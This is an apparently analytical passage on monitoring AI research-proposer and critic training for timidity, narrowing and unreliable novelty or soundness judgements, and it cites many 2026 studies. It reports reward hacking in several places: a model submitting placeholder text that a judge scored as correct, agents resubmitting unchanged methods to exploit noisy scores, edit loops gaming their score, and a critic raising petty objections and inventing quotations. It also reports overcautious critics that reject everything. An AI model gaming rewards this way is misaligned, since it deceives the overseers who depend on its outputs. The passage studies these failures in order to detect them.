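On 30 open research questions, experts rated the trained model's ideas as more novel than the original model's, with average scores of 3.43 and 2.83 out of 5. Part of the gain may come from selection, because the trained model produced ten ideas per question and submitted the one it rated most novel. Without that step, a language-model judge still gave the trained model higher novelty scores, 4.14 against 3.77 on one set of questions. Training to match recent, highly rated papers may therefore have led a small model to produce more novel ideas, while still discouraging ideas that nobody had published. The system has no refutation penalty, so it does not show how a critic that tested the ideas would have affected their novelty.

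Rewarding ideas that scientists like might also favour expected ideas. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, scientists' willingness to adopt a hypothesis depended more than twice as much on how likely they thought it was to be true (coefficient 0.31) as on its novelty (0.12).

In one exploit reported in *Debate as Reward*, the model learned to submit placeholder text such as "your answer here" instead of an idea. The judge, which had the published abstract, filled in the missing idea itself, found that it matched, and gave full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the training data and was close to 1 by the eleventh. In effect, the model abstained and received the reward for a correct answer. The researchers discovered this only by reading rewarded outputs, because the reward curve alone looked like successful training.

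## Measuring the loss of novelty and risk-taking during a run

A proposer that becomes timid earns a steadier reward, so its reward curve will look healthy. To notice the change, a designer needs other records and has to set up most of them before training begins.

### Preparing the run

Before training, the designer samples a few hundred hypotheses from the proposer as a baseline for boldness, novelty and diversity, using a fixed list of research questions that the training never uses. The designer then asks the same questions at intervals during the run. Without a baseline, any timidity in the final model could have been there from the start, as some of the narrowness in the experiment by Si and colleagues was. Keeping the questions fixed ensures that hypotheses don't look more timid just because later questions had more predictable answers. Sampling the baseline twice shows how much the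 figures vary by chance.

The designer also has to choose a background forecaster, the model or panel that estimates how likely each hypothesis is without the proposer's reasoning, and keep it fixed during the run. Its instructions and literature should stay the same, and it should not have access to the proposer's arguments or the critic's verdicts. A forecaster that learned from the run would rate whatever the proposer kept claiming as more likely, so even an unchanged proposer would look more timid each week. If the proposer's own model made the forecasts, training would change the forecasts as well as the hypotheses.

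Language models are probably better suited to this job than to scoring novelty. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared many automated novelty measures with 25,139 expert ratings and found that none performed well. But models' forecasts also match scientists' judgements only loosely, so the designer should first test the forecaster on hypotheses that experiments have since settled. Those results should be newer than the forecaster's training data, which could otherwise contain the answers.

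During the run, the system should log every proposal, including abstentions and hypotheses that a filter discarded before the critic saw them. A filter can narrow a system's output even if the proposer has not changed. Suppose a proposer offers five kinds of hypothesis equally often, and the critic passes 60% of one kind and 10% of each of the others. The favoured kind makes up 20% of the proposals but 60% of the survivors, so someone who saw only the survivors would wrongly attribute the narrowing to the proposer.

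Logs this complete seem to be uncommon. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Locking each entry before the result arrives also helps. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had their AI agents describe each method in a short paper and froze the text before testing, so that no agent could reword its idea to fit the outcome.

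The remaining preparation, which takes the most computation, is to train a matched copy of the proposer with the same starting model, questions, critic and computing budget, but with λ set to zero. Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's output without any special penalty for errors, so a loss of boldness in the penalised proposer does not by itself show that the penalty caused it. If bold claims fall from 50% to 10% of the penalised proposer's output, but only to 35% of the matched copy's, the penalty accounts for 25 of the 40 points lost and something else accounts for the other 15.

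To measure the penalty's effect, a designer needs several runs with it and several without. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time, the best method in each version closed between 17.1% and 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score, but repeat runs of the same version differed by more than the versions did.

Finding no difference between the copies can also mislead. If every surviving claim earns the same reward, every refuted claim loses the same λ, and the system trains with GRPO, then dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, so both copies receive identical advantages. Both may become timid because only surviving claims earn a reward, and the penalty would still look harmless in the comparison.

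### Why a falling refutation rate misleads

The easiest figure to follow is the share of hypotheses that the critic refutes, and a fall in it looks like progress. Suppose the critic refutes 80% of bold claims and 10% of safe ones, and the proposer begins with equal numbers of each. As training goes on, bold claims shrink to 10% of its output:

start: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.45

later: 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.17

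The overall refutation rate has fallen from 45% to 17%, although neither kind of claim has become more reliable. Of every hundred hypotheses, the number of bold ones that survive has fallen from ten to two. The overall rate could fall even if both kinds got worse. If 85% of bold hypotheses and 15% of timid ones were refuted, the later mix would give an overall rate of 22%, still below the original 45%.

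The solution is to report refutation rates separately for each level of boldness, measured in bands of the background forecast such as "below 10%" and "10% to 30%". If the designer also wants a single number, weighting the current rates by the original mix of claims gives 45% here, which correctly shows no improvement. The bands should be narrow at the safe end, because a proposer could move from claims forecast at 75% to claims forecast at 99% and still be in an "above 70%" band.

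The survival rate in the bold band also gives some indication of which claims the proposer has dropped. Against the first critic in the earlier examples, a claim with a background forecast of 5% and no other support survives 14% of the time, while one whose supporting evidence raises its probability to 40% survives 44% of the time. If the proposer gave up only its unsupported long shots, its remaining bold claims would survive more often. In the example their survival rate stays at 20% while their number falls by four-fifths, so the proposer is probably dropping supported and unsupported claims alike. This inference requires a fair number of claims, because with only ten bold claims a survival rate of 20% has a standard error of about 13 points.

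### Varied wording, repeated ideas

Measures of diversity can mislead because hypotheses that look different in writing can amount to the same idea. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a loop where a language model edits a machine-learning program, runs the new version, and keeps the edit if a chosen score improves by more than a noise threshold. The loop ran on four tasks: training a small language model from scratch, teaching a model to follow instructions, teaching one to solve mathematics problems, and improving a program that writes prompts. Nobody trained the model proposing the edits during these runs, and a failed edit used up an attempt but brought no other penalty. The model could see a summary of its earlier edits, though.

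He and colleagues computed four measures:

- Surface diversity compares the text of the 20 most recently accepted edits. For each of the 190 pairs, a program counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one edit into the other, and scales the count by length. Changing "0.95" to "0.96" replaces one character in four, a distance of 0.25. The measure is the average over all pairs.
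- Semantic diversity starts from a one-sentence description of what each edit is for. A model called Sentence-BERT turns the descriptions into embeddings, and a clustering algorithm groups those that lie close together, with at least five to a group. The measure counts the groups that gained a member in the last 20 iterations.
- Mechanism entropy sorts the 20 latest accepted edits into nine categories, such as optimiser settings, architecture and data, and takes the entropy of the category shares. It uses natural logarithms, so e raised to the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally common categories.
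- Corpus similarity compares each description with 1.1 million abstracts of papers on language processing and machine learning from before 2024. The measure is the average similarity to the closest abstract.

Surface diversity stayed almost flat over 500 iterations on all four tasks, while the number of semantic clusters fell by 50% to 70%. On the instruction-following task, surface diversity stayed between 0.66 and 0.68, but mechanism entropy fell from 1.76 at iteration 30 to 1.18 at iteration 300, equivalent to a drop from 5.8 categories to 3.3. Corpus similarity rose from 0.60 to 0.72.

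By iteration 200 of the first task, 74% of accepted edits in the logs adjusted the optimiser or the schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A typical edit lengthened the warm-up period from 200 steps to 220. The text of these edits still varied because they changed different numbers on different lines.

The decline does not seem to depend on one choice of method. It persisted when He and colleagues changed the embedding model, the clustering algorithm and the categories, and when people did the sorting. Corpus similarity is the weakest of the four measures. Its correlation with researchers' ratings of how novel the edits were was only −0.47, and it is a poor guide to boldness because a familiar phrase can describe an unlikely claim.

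Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, found the same split in a proposer they trained with GRPO and a reward model that predicts whether an idea will improve a system. Measures of wording changed by 2% to 8% during training, and measures of the underlying methods by 18% to 29%. More accurate reward models made the narrowing worse. As their accuracy at ranking pairs of ideas rose from 55% to 67% and then 83%, the most common family of methods grew from 49.1% of the output to 58.8% and then 62.5%, so a designer cannot assume that a better critic will restore variety.

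Measured diversity also depends on which hypotheses the designer compares. A proposer might give eight different answers to one question and then give the same eight to every other question. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) handles this by measuring diversity both among ideas generated from the same papers and across the whole collection.

### Gains that disappear on other tests

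He and colleagues also checked whether the improvements were real. The loop received only its own score, so they tested the programs on related benchmarks withheld from the proposer. On the mathematics task, the loop's score rose by 11.7 percentage points, but scores on the two outside benchmarks rose by only 4.5 and 4.4 points. By iteration 300, the gains inside the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains outside it across the four tasks.

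To test whether outside benchmarks are harder to improve, He and colleagues applied 12 edits from published recipes that were known to work. On average, 93% of the gain carried over to them, compared with 11% for eight edits designed to exploit the loop's score. When they ran a version that picked edits at random from a list the model had written at the start, 74% to 81% of the gain carried over.

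The ordinary loop compares worse with the random version than those percentages suggest. On the mathematics task, the random version gained 5.6 points inside the loop and kept about 4.1 outside it, while the ordinary loop gained 11.7 and kept about 4.4. On the other tasks too, the ordinary loop's outside gain was at most slightly larger. Choosing edits in response to the score roughly doubled the gain inside the loop but added little to the gain outside it.

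The proposed remedy, Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling (DAPS), adds three components to the loop. The proposer drafts eight edits, and code picks among them with weights that favour neglected categories. By default, the weight is one divided by the category's recent share, so an edit from a category with a 5% share gets ten times the weight of one from a category with 50%. A memory of the last 200 accepted edits blocks drafts with descriptions too similar to any of theirs. Every ten iterations, a gate compares the gain inside the loop with the gain on an audit benchmark and restores an earlier version of the program if the gap is too wide.

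| Version of the loop (average of four tasks) | Gain inside the loop, relative to the ordinary loop | Share of gain that carried over to audit benchmarks | Share that carried over to blind benchmarks | Fall in semantic clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 100% | 44% | 41% | 68% |
| Category weights and memory only | 98.6% | 71% | 67% | 28% |
| Gate only | 95.3% | 67% | 62% | 55% |
| All of DAPS | 98.3% | 79% | 74% | 21% |

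No part of the system read the blind benchmarks, so their results are the most trustworthy. DAPS added only about 1.4% to the running time. Making the proposer's output more random, a common first idea, barely helped, and the number of clusters still fell by 61%.

The smaller fall in clusters is partly a product of how DAPS works, because it blocks edits with similar descriptions and the cluster count depends on how similar the descriptions are. This overlap does not account for the better results on the blind benchmarks. The gate-only row also suggests that narrowing and false progress are different problems, since the gate removed much of the false progress but the number of clusters still fell by more than half.

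DAPS would address only part of the problem for a system that proposes hypotheses. Its weights and memory spread the proposals over more kinds of idea, but nothing in it favours improbable claims, so a proposer could meet its criteria with varied but timid hypotheses.

### How far to trust a novelty score

A designer might prefer to ask a language model how novel each hypothesis is, but the answer can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, collected two groups of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference: top-rated papers whose reviewers praised their originality, and bottom-rated papers whose reviewers disputed it. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ideas in a single attempt, and assumed these were less novel than the best human ideas. In 30 blind comparisons between the two, a professor of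 computer science preferred the human idea every time.

Six language models then judged the ideas under various prompts. One prompt stated that conference reviewers had found one idea of a pair novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning the reviewers. On pairs that included a generated idea, switching from the first prompt to the second reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Some of these changes may have been to a tie, which counted as an error. Even so, the model gave different answers about the same two ideas, so its verdicts were unstable whether or not the labels were right.

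Neither related papers nor more reasoning reliably made the judges more accurate. Giving them related papers improved accuracy for only some models, and by at most 16 points. One judge initially rated an idea joining two concepts as novel, as the reviewers had, but after reading separate papers on each concept, it classified the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. Reducing the models' reasoning never lowered accuracy by more than seven points, and it improved accuracy for some models.

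In comparisons between a stronger and a weaker idea generator, changing the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average, and moved the stronger generator's share of wins by up to 29 points. This result matters most for monitoring because comparing a proposer before and after training is the same kind of comparison. Using one prompt for the whole run makes the scores consistent, but another reasonable prompt might have shown the opposite trend. It would be safer to use several prompts and believe only a change that appears under all of them.

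Judges may also give high novelty scores to text that only sounds novel. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that language models consistently gave high novelty scores to generated research questions, but experts who did not know the source found many of them less original. The experts noted that these questions imitated how papers describe a gap in the literature. A proposer's novelty score can therefore rise or fall during training because its style changes, even if its ideas stay the same.

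### Checking novelty claim by claim

It is easier to check whether a particular claim already appears in a particular paper. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, built a system called ClaimNov that does this. It splits a proposal into one to four claims, each about a problem, a method, a resource or a result. For each claim it finds the most similar earlier claims of the same type, and a language model rates how fully each one covers the new claim, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully covered). The system converts these ratings to numbers between 0 and 1, puts them in descending order as e₁, e₂ and so on, and computes

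coverage = (e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.25e₃ + …) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …)

novelty of the claim = 1 − coverage.

The coverage score alone can be misleading. If one earlier paper fully covers a claim and nine others are unrelated, the score is 0.50, so an already published claim appears half novel. ClaimNov therefore gives the matched claims and their sources to a stronger model, which decides whether the proposal as a whole is novel.

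Liu and colleagues tested ClaimNov and seven existing novelty checks, most of them from systems that generate research ideas. They reworded 95 recent papers as 380 proposals that look new. A good check should reject a proposal if the original paper is in its collection and accept it otherwise. They also collected 400 generated ideas that were absent from earlier papers but contained at least one contribution that researchers later published, so rejecting one of these is a false alarm.

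| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Still rejected after removing the original (of 380) | False alarms on later-published ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |

ScholarEval raised no false alarms because it rejected nothing. ResearchAgent's check rejected 260 proposals that nothing in its collection anticipated. Liu and colleagues had to choose a pass mark for these two systems, which have no fixed one of their own. The middle column shows whether a check rejects a proposal because of the earlier paper or would have rejected it anyway, so it is worth copying in any system.

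Checking claims separately helped ClaimNov only because the final judge weighed them together. When any proposal with even one already-known central claim was rejected, false alarms rose to 56.8%. Most good research builds on something known. In another test, Liu and colleagues added one published contribution to each of 100 novel proposals. ClaimNov accepted 91 of these altered proposals, and CoI-Agent accepted 76.

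These results cover only AI research, and the checks searched prepared collections of 20 to about 400 papers instead of the whole literature. The same model that wrote the disguised proposals also judged them. The gap between ClaimNov and CoI-Agent on whole proposals may be due to chance.

A poor novelty check does less harm when it monitors a run than when it filters proposals. If the share of truly novel proposals fell from 60% to 30%, then given the error rates in the table, the measured share would fall from about 60% to 32% with ClaimNov and from 29% to 14% with the first AI Scientist's check. Both checks would show novelty roughly halving, though no check of this kind measures boldness. The measured trend is reliable only if the error rates stay the same, and they may not if training changes the style of the proposals. As a filter, the first AI Scientist's check would reject half of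 the ideas that researchers later found worth publishing.

### When narrowing is harmless

A proposer should narrow its search if it has found the right answer. For example, Chen and colleagues had agents look for ways to train small language models out of faults such as deception and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Yet scores kept improving, and for all ten faults the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For two of the faults, the agents also switched to a different kind of training once it started to do better, which a proposer stuck in a habit would not do.

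The contrast with *Beneath the Diff* suggests using results outside the loop as the main test. If they improve as much as results inside it, the proposer has probably converged on something useful. But with hypotheses, the designer must choose the outside measure carefully, because safe claims replicate very well. In the example where bold claims shrink from 50% to 10% of the output, suppose that independent experiments confirm half of the surviving bold claims and all of the surviving safe ones. The replication rate among survivors then rises from 91% to 99%.

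A better measure is how unexpected the confirmed claims were. Each confirmed claim scores log₂(1/background forecast) bits, so one forecast at 10% scores 3.32 bits and one forecast at 95% scores 0.07. The total per hundred hypotheses falls from about 20 bits to 9, so the laboratory learns less than half as much from the same number of tests.

The designer should also track the best result in each batch, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues matters more for discovery than the average. But the top score is usually too high, because it reflects luck as well as quality. If 150 equally good methods are scored with a random error whose standard deviation is 2 points, the top score will be about 5 points too high on average. The designer should therefore keep the batch size constant and retest the winners on fresh data. Agents can also learn to exploit the luck. In 26 of the 39 cases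 of cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score.

The best-of-several score should also be measured on questions outside the training set. In the study by Zou and colleagues, training raised both the average reward and the best-of-eight reward on the task it used. On other tasks, the average fell slightly and the best-of-eight reward barely changed. The practical harm from lost variety can be small. When engineers tested the ideas in a real recommendation system, a version trained to keep its methods varied succeeded on 69% of first attempts, compared with 68% for the ordinary version. With three attempts, the rates were 83% and 79%, as expected if variety helps mainly when the first idea fails.

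A proposer can get good results without having found the best approach, so it makes sense to reopen the search occasionally. Chen and colleagues did something like this for two of the faults by accepting only methods that a language model rated as sufficiently novel. On the benchmarks, the new winning methods did at least as well as the earlier ones. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the new method was much better for one fault, where the agents had probably settled too early, and worse for the other.

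A designer can run a similar test on hypotheses using the log from the start of the run. The designer gives the critic a sample of bold claims that the proposer made before training but no longer makes. If these claims turn out to be true about as often as the background forecast predicts, the proposer was right to drop them. If they are true much more often, the proposer has stopped making claims that it had good reason to make.

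| Sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The overall refutation rate falls, but the rate at each level of boldness does not | The proposer has moved to safer claims | Compare the share of bold claims with the copies trained at λ = 0 |
| The refutation rate falls at every level of boldness | Better hypotheses, vaguer wording or a weaker critic | Apply the entropy test for vagueness, and give the critic a fixed set of old claims |
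| Bold claims become equally rare with and without the penalty | The reward for survival, narrowing from training itself, or normalisation that cancels λ | Inspect the advantages that bold and safe claims receive |
| Proposals stay varied, but survivors become alike | A filter or the critic is doing the narrowing | Audit the critic on bold claims known to be true |
| Wording stays varied, but there are fewer kinds of idea, and outside results stall | The proposer is exploiting the score | Test on a blind benchmark, then go back to an earlier version |
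| There are fewer kinds of idea, but outside results and retested winners keep improving | Convergence on a good approach | Test some of the abandoned ideas |
| The novelty score changes, but background forecasts and kinds of idea do not | The judge is responding to style | Repeat with other prompts and ask experts about a sample |

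## Checking whether the critic rejects sound hypotheses

A proposer that has stopped making bold claims may be reacting to the size of the penalty, or to a critic that refutes claims it should have passed. To find out which, the designer can test the critic on hypotheses already known to be true or false. The critic may be accurate, wrongly reject sound hypotheses of all kinds, or wrongly reject surprising ones in particular, and each result needs a different fix.

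### The effect of telling a critic to be strict

The easiest way to make a critic more rigorous is to change its instructions. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *SoundnessBench*. They took 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and removed the results. They asked 12 language models whether each planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. The benchmark labels 641 of the proposals as sound and 458 as unsound.

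| Instructions (average of 12 models) | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8% | 74.0% | 17.8 points |
| Reject unless the proposal is clearly strong | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16.3 points |

A critic that guessed at random would have a difference of zero, however often it approved proposals. The strict instructions cut false approvals by almost three-quarters but did not make the models better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

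Models varied widely around these averages. Under the ordinary instructions, GPT-5.4 was the best of the twelve, approving 74.6% of sound proposals and 35.4% of unsound ones. Under the strict instructions, it approved no proposals of either kind, so a proposer trained against it with GRPO would learn nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 improved under the strict instructions, with the gap between its approval rates for sound and unsound proposals rising from 25 to 39 points. A designer therefore has to measure a prompt's effect on the model that will act as critic.

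Most of the labels come from the soundness scores that conference reviewers gave to the full papers, so a proposal may count as sound partly because its results were good. As a check, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. By their labels, the strict instructions lowered approval of sound proposals from 91.1% to 32.5% and of unsound ones from 64.8% to 15.0%, so the pattern does not depend on the conference reviewers' scores.

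Ho and colleagues measured soundness and deliberately left out novelty. They found that a strict critic can reject most sound proposals, but they did not measure whether the rejected ones were more surprising than the sound ones it accepted. The benchmark alone therefore cannot identify which critics would make a proposer timid.

*Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a 2026 benchmark, tested whole pipelines in which models propose, criticise and try to refute scientific claims. It covered five models and three kinds of task: checking biomedical claims, running synthetic statistical experiments and assessing novelty. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious and often answered "uncertain" instead of risking a wrong verdict. In many conditions they accepted no claims, so they made no true discoveries and the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false, was undefined.

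GPT-5.4, by contrast, labelled nearly all claims in this benchmark valid, with a false discovery rate of 0.75. When a critic accepts almost everything, that rate is close to the share of false claims in the test set, so it is a poor measure of the model's judgement. The same model rejected every proposal under the strict SoundnessBench prompt, which suggests that a critic's harshness depends on the whole set-up and that the designer should test the critic exactly as it will run.

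### Planting hypotheses with known answers

To detect whether a critic is harsh towards surprising claims, the designer needs true hypotheses that the critic could not have learned about in training. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to study errors in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 mistakes in 30 astrophysics and machine learning preprints posted after the models' training data ended, then gave AI reviewers the altered papers and clean copies.

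For most of the twelve reviewers, fewer than 10% of the objections to clean copies were plainly wrong. Mathematical objections were much less reliable. When the stronger systems raised them against clean machine-learning papers, 67% were wrong, compared with 3% of general objections. A critic can therefore have a low overall error rate even if one kind of objection it raises is usually wrong.

An audit for timidity would plant true hypotheses instead of errors. The designer collects results published after the critic's training data ends and asks experts who have not seen them how likely each was. The audit might use 100 hypotheses that the experts gave at least an 80% chance and 100 that they gave at most 20%. The designer rewrites them all in the proposer's usual format and mixes them with the proposer's real output, so that the critic cannot treat the planted hypotheses differently.

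*SciPredict* (2026) is one possible source, since it collects the outcomes of experiments in papers published after March 2025. A critic trained on more recent data would need later papers. The benchmark also withholds web search, because a model could otherwise look up the answer. If the critic needs search, the designer can limit it to pages from before the result. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested a date cutoff of this kind on yes-or-no questions about results newer than the model's training data. Claude Sonnet scored 0.57 without search, 0.67 with unrestricted search and 0.58 with the cutoff. The cutoff removed nearly all the benefit of searching, as would be expected if the model had been finding the answers.

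Xing's *TRIAGE* uses the outcomes of past clinical trials to evaluate agents that try to refute proposed drug targets. These outcomes are clear, but the older trials may be in a model's training data. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial worlds, some with familiar laws and "twins" of these with altered laws. Only 2 of its 22 graded trials used a familiar world, too few to compare the two kinds.

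The audit should also include false hypotheses, because a critic that approves everything would never refute a true one. The designer can make them by reversing the true ones. For example, if a trial unexpectedly found that a drug raises blood pressure, the claim that it lowers blood pressure is false but expected. A critic that judges by expectation alone will refute the true claim and approve the false one.

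### How much 200 planted hypotheses can show

Suppose the critic refutes 12 of the 100 expected true hypotheses and 30 of the 100 surprising ones. Then

gap = 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18

standard error = √(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.30 × 0.70/100) = 0.056.

The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 to 29 points. The critic is almost certainly harsher on surprising true hypotheses, but the interval is too wide to show whether the problem is mild or severe.

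If the critic had refuted 20 of the surprising hypotheses instead of 30, the gap would be 8 points and the interval would run from −2 to 18. This result would not show that the critic is fair. Measuring a gap of that size to within 5 points would take about 400 hypotheses of each kind. Several hypotheses from the same paper provide less information than the same number from separate papers, so the designer should calculate the interval by resampling whole papers, as Zubeldia and colleagues did.

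Some published claims are false, and surprising ones are more likely to be. In the earlier example, a single positive result raised the probability that a claim was true from 5% to only 49%. A second independent positive result would raise it to 94%. If six of the 100 surprising hypotheses were false and the critic refuted 90% of those six, about five correct refutations would count as mistakes. The designer should therefore plant only surprising results that other researchers have replicated or that rest on very strong evidence, even though this makes suitable examples scarce.

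A more basic objection to reading the gap as bias is that even a critic with perfect judgement would doubt surprising claims more, because most of them are false. The audit includes only true claims, so this reasonable doubt looks like a fault.

The designer can answer the objection by running the audit twice, first with the hypothesis alone and then with the evidence that established it. A gap in the first run shows how far the critic relies on the background forecast. That reliance may be sensible, but a low forecast is not a refutation, so the system should not penalize the proposer by λ for it. The evidence in the second run is strong enough to convince someone who started with the right doubts, so a critic that still refutes the surprising claims much more often is giving the background forecast too much weight. That is one explanation for why grant reviewers penalize novel proposals.

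The table gives invented results for four critics, as refutations per 100 planted hypotheses when the critic has the evidence.

| Critic | True and expected | True but surprising | False but expected | False and surprising | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 5 | 90 | 90 | Leave the critic alone and look at the proposer's reward |
| Harsh towards everything | 40 | 40 | 95 | 95 | Require stronger evidence for a refutation |
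| Harsh towards surprises | 5 | 40 | 60 | 98 | Separate the test result from the background forecast |
| Approves nearly everything | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | Replace the critic or give it better tests |

The third critic is the most likely to make a proposer timid. It also accepts 40% of the false claims that everyone expected to be true, so the laboratory has a second reason to repair it. A designer who tested the critics only on surprising false claims would think the third was the best of the four.

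If the critic rejects sound hypotheses because they seem unlikely, the designer can ask it two separate questions: how likely the claim was before the test, and how much more probable the test result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Only the second answer should count towards a refutation. Telling the critic to "be open to surprising ideas" is a weaker fix, because it may make the critic approve more claims of every kind, sound or not.

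### Ruling out unfair tests

A critic can also reject a sound hypothesis by testing something outside the hypothesis. *Let the Abyss Stare Back* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes DASES, a system that lets the critic invent new tests but requires each one to preserve the meaning of the task or be a legitimate extreme case of it. The designer also decides in advance how large a failure counts as a refutation, so the critic cannot raise the standard after seeing the candidate.

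In the single case study, DASES searched for a better loss function for an image classifier. The loss function is the formula for the error that training tries to reduce, and it was the only thing the proposer could change. Each image showed a circle, a square, a triangle or another polygon, and the correct label depended only on the shape. But in the training images, each shape usually appeared on its own kind of background, so a classifier could do well by using the background and ignoring the shape.

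The critic was allowed to alter an image only in ways that kept the shape the same and recognisable to a person. For example, it could put a circle on the background that usually went with squares, draw only the circle's outline or blur the image. Without this rule, the critic could defeat any classifier by making the images unreadable.

Cross-entropy, the standard loss function, scored 94.2% on images like those used in training but 43.8% on the critic's tests, and harder tests of shape lowered this to 31.6%. After more rounds, a new loss function passed with 54.4%, though it still failed on nearly half the test images. A further set of tests lowered its score by only 0.1 points. These figures need caution because their table's caption labels them "predicted".

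The new function beat cross-entropy in all 13 comparisons on standard collections of real images, but by less than one percentage point in 12 of them. Li and colleagues give no margins of error, although 13 gains out of 13 would be unlikely if the two functions were equally good. These results don't show how much the validity conditions helped, because the study does not compare the critic with one allowed to use unfair tests. POPPER's relevance checker is better evidence that restricting tests matters, but the errors it prevented were false approvals.

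For a scientific hypothesis, the conditions would describe the claim's scope. If a proposer predicts that compound 7 will kill more leukaemia cells than nine other compounds at a stated dose, the critic may test this on cells from new patients or in a different laboratory, but not on healthy cells or at a dose so high that every compound kills all the cells. Someone other than the proposer should write these conditions, because the proposer could define the scope so narrowly that no fair test would have a real chance of refuting the hypothesis.

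### What to pay the critic for

A critic that earns a point for every refutation gains nothing by agreeing that a claim is sound. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed the consequences in an experiment at Google DeepMind. One model both solved mathematics problems and criticised the solutions, while a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. If a fraction r of the judge's votes favoured the solver, the solver earned r and the critic earned 1 − r.

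The critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded and often complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. A second prompt asking for the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour. The reward had overridden the instructions, so a designer cannot rely on a prompt to keep a critic fair.

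Rewarding refutations still improved the solver's accuracy. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the solver trained with the judge alone, and stayed near its peak instead of falling as the solver learned to fool the judge. The petty objections seldom won a majority of the judge's votes, which limited the harm. This protection depended on the judge and on a limit of 150 words per critique. In early trials without the limit, the critic won almost every time. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often failed to catch them.

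*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a similar dependence without training the models. A critic improved a weak judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

The main alternative to rewarding refutation is to reward the critic for correct verdicts, including correct decisions not to reject a claim. Kenton and colleagues tried this, using an answer key to score the verdicts, and the critic learned to classify solutions fairly well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly.

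*ReCrit* (2026) sets out a more detailed reward for a critic whose comments a model uses to revise its answer. The critic earns 1 if a wrong answer becomes right and 0.6 if a right answer stays right. It loses 1 if a right answer becomes wrong and 0.1 if a wrong answer stays wrong. The large penalty for spoiling a right answer addresses the danger, reported in *Critique-RL* (2025), that a critic trained on an indirect reward based on the revised answer can become more aggressive and more likely to turn correct answers into incorrect ones.

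Even this reward would not protect bold hypotheses. Suppose that refuting a false claim earned the critic 1 and refuting a true one cost it 1, while passing a true claim earned 0.6 and passing a false one cost 0.1. For a claim that is true with probability p,

refuting without a test earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

passing without a test earns 0.6p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.7p − 0.1.

Refuting has a higher expected reward whenever p is below about 41%. For a bold claim with p = 0.10, the critic would get an average reward of 0.80 by refuting it without reading it. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports a similar case. About 75% of the solutions in one training set were wrong, and a model rewarded for correct verdicts soon tended to call every solution false.

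One fix is to give the critic a larger reward for the rarer kind of correct verdict. If one bold claim in ten is true, the critic could get 9 points for correctly passing a claim and 1 point for correctly refuting one. It would then average 0.9 points per claim whether it refuted everything or passed everything. If it instead ran a test with the error rates from the earlier example (a = 0.05, b = 0.90), it would average 0.855 + 0.81, or about 1.67 points. The designer has to set these weights separately for each level of boldness.

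A critic can also reach a correct verdict through bad reasoning. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that a critic choosing between two verdicts can be right half the time by guessing. Training improved when the reward filtered out some of the noise from these lucky guesses.

### When nobody knows the right verdict

All these rewards require someone to know whether the claim was true, which is seldom possible with a new hypothesis. Rewarding agreement with other critics avoids this requirement, but it could make AI critics harsher on surprising claims if they agree because they learned the same expectations from the same training literature. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers in the *Nature* family of journals and found an overlap of 21.0% between pairs of AI reviewers, against 3.1% between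 pairs of human reviewers.

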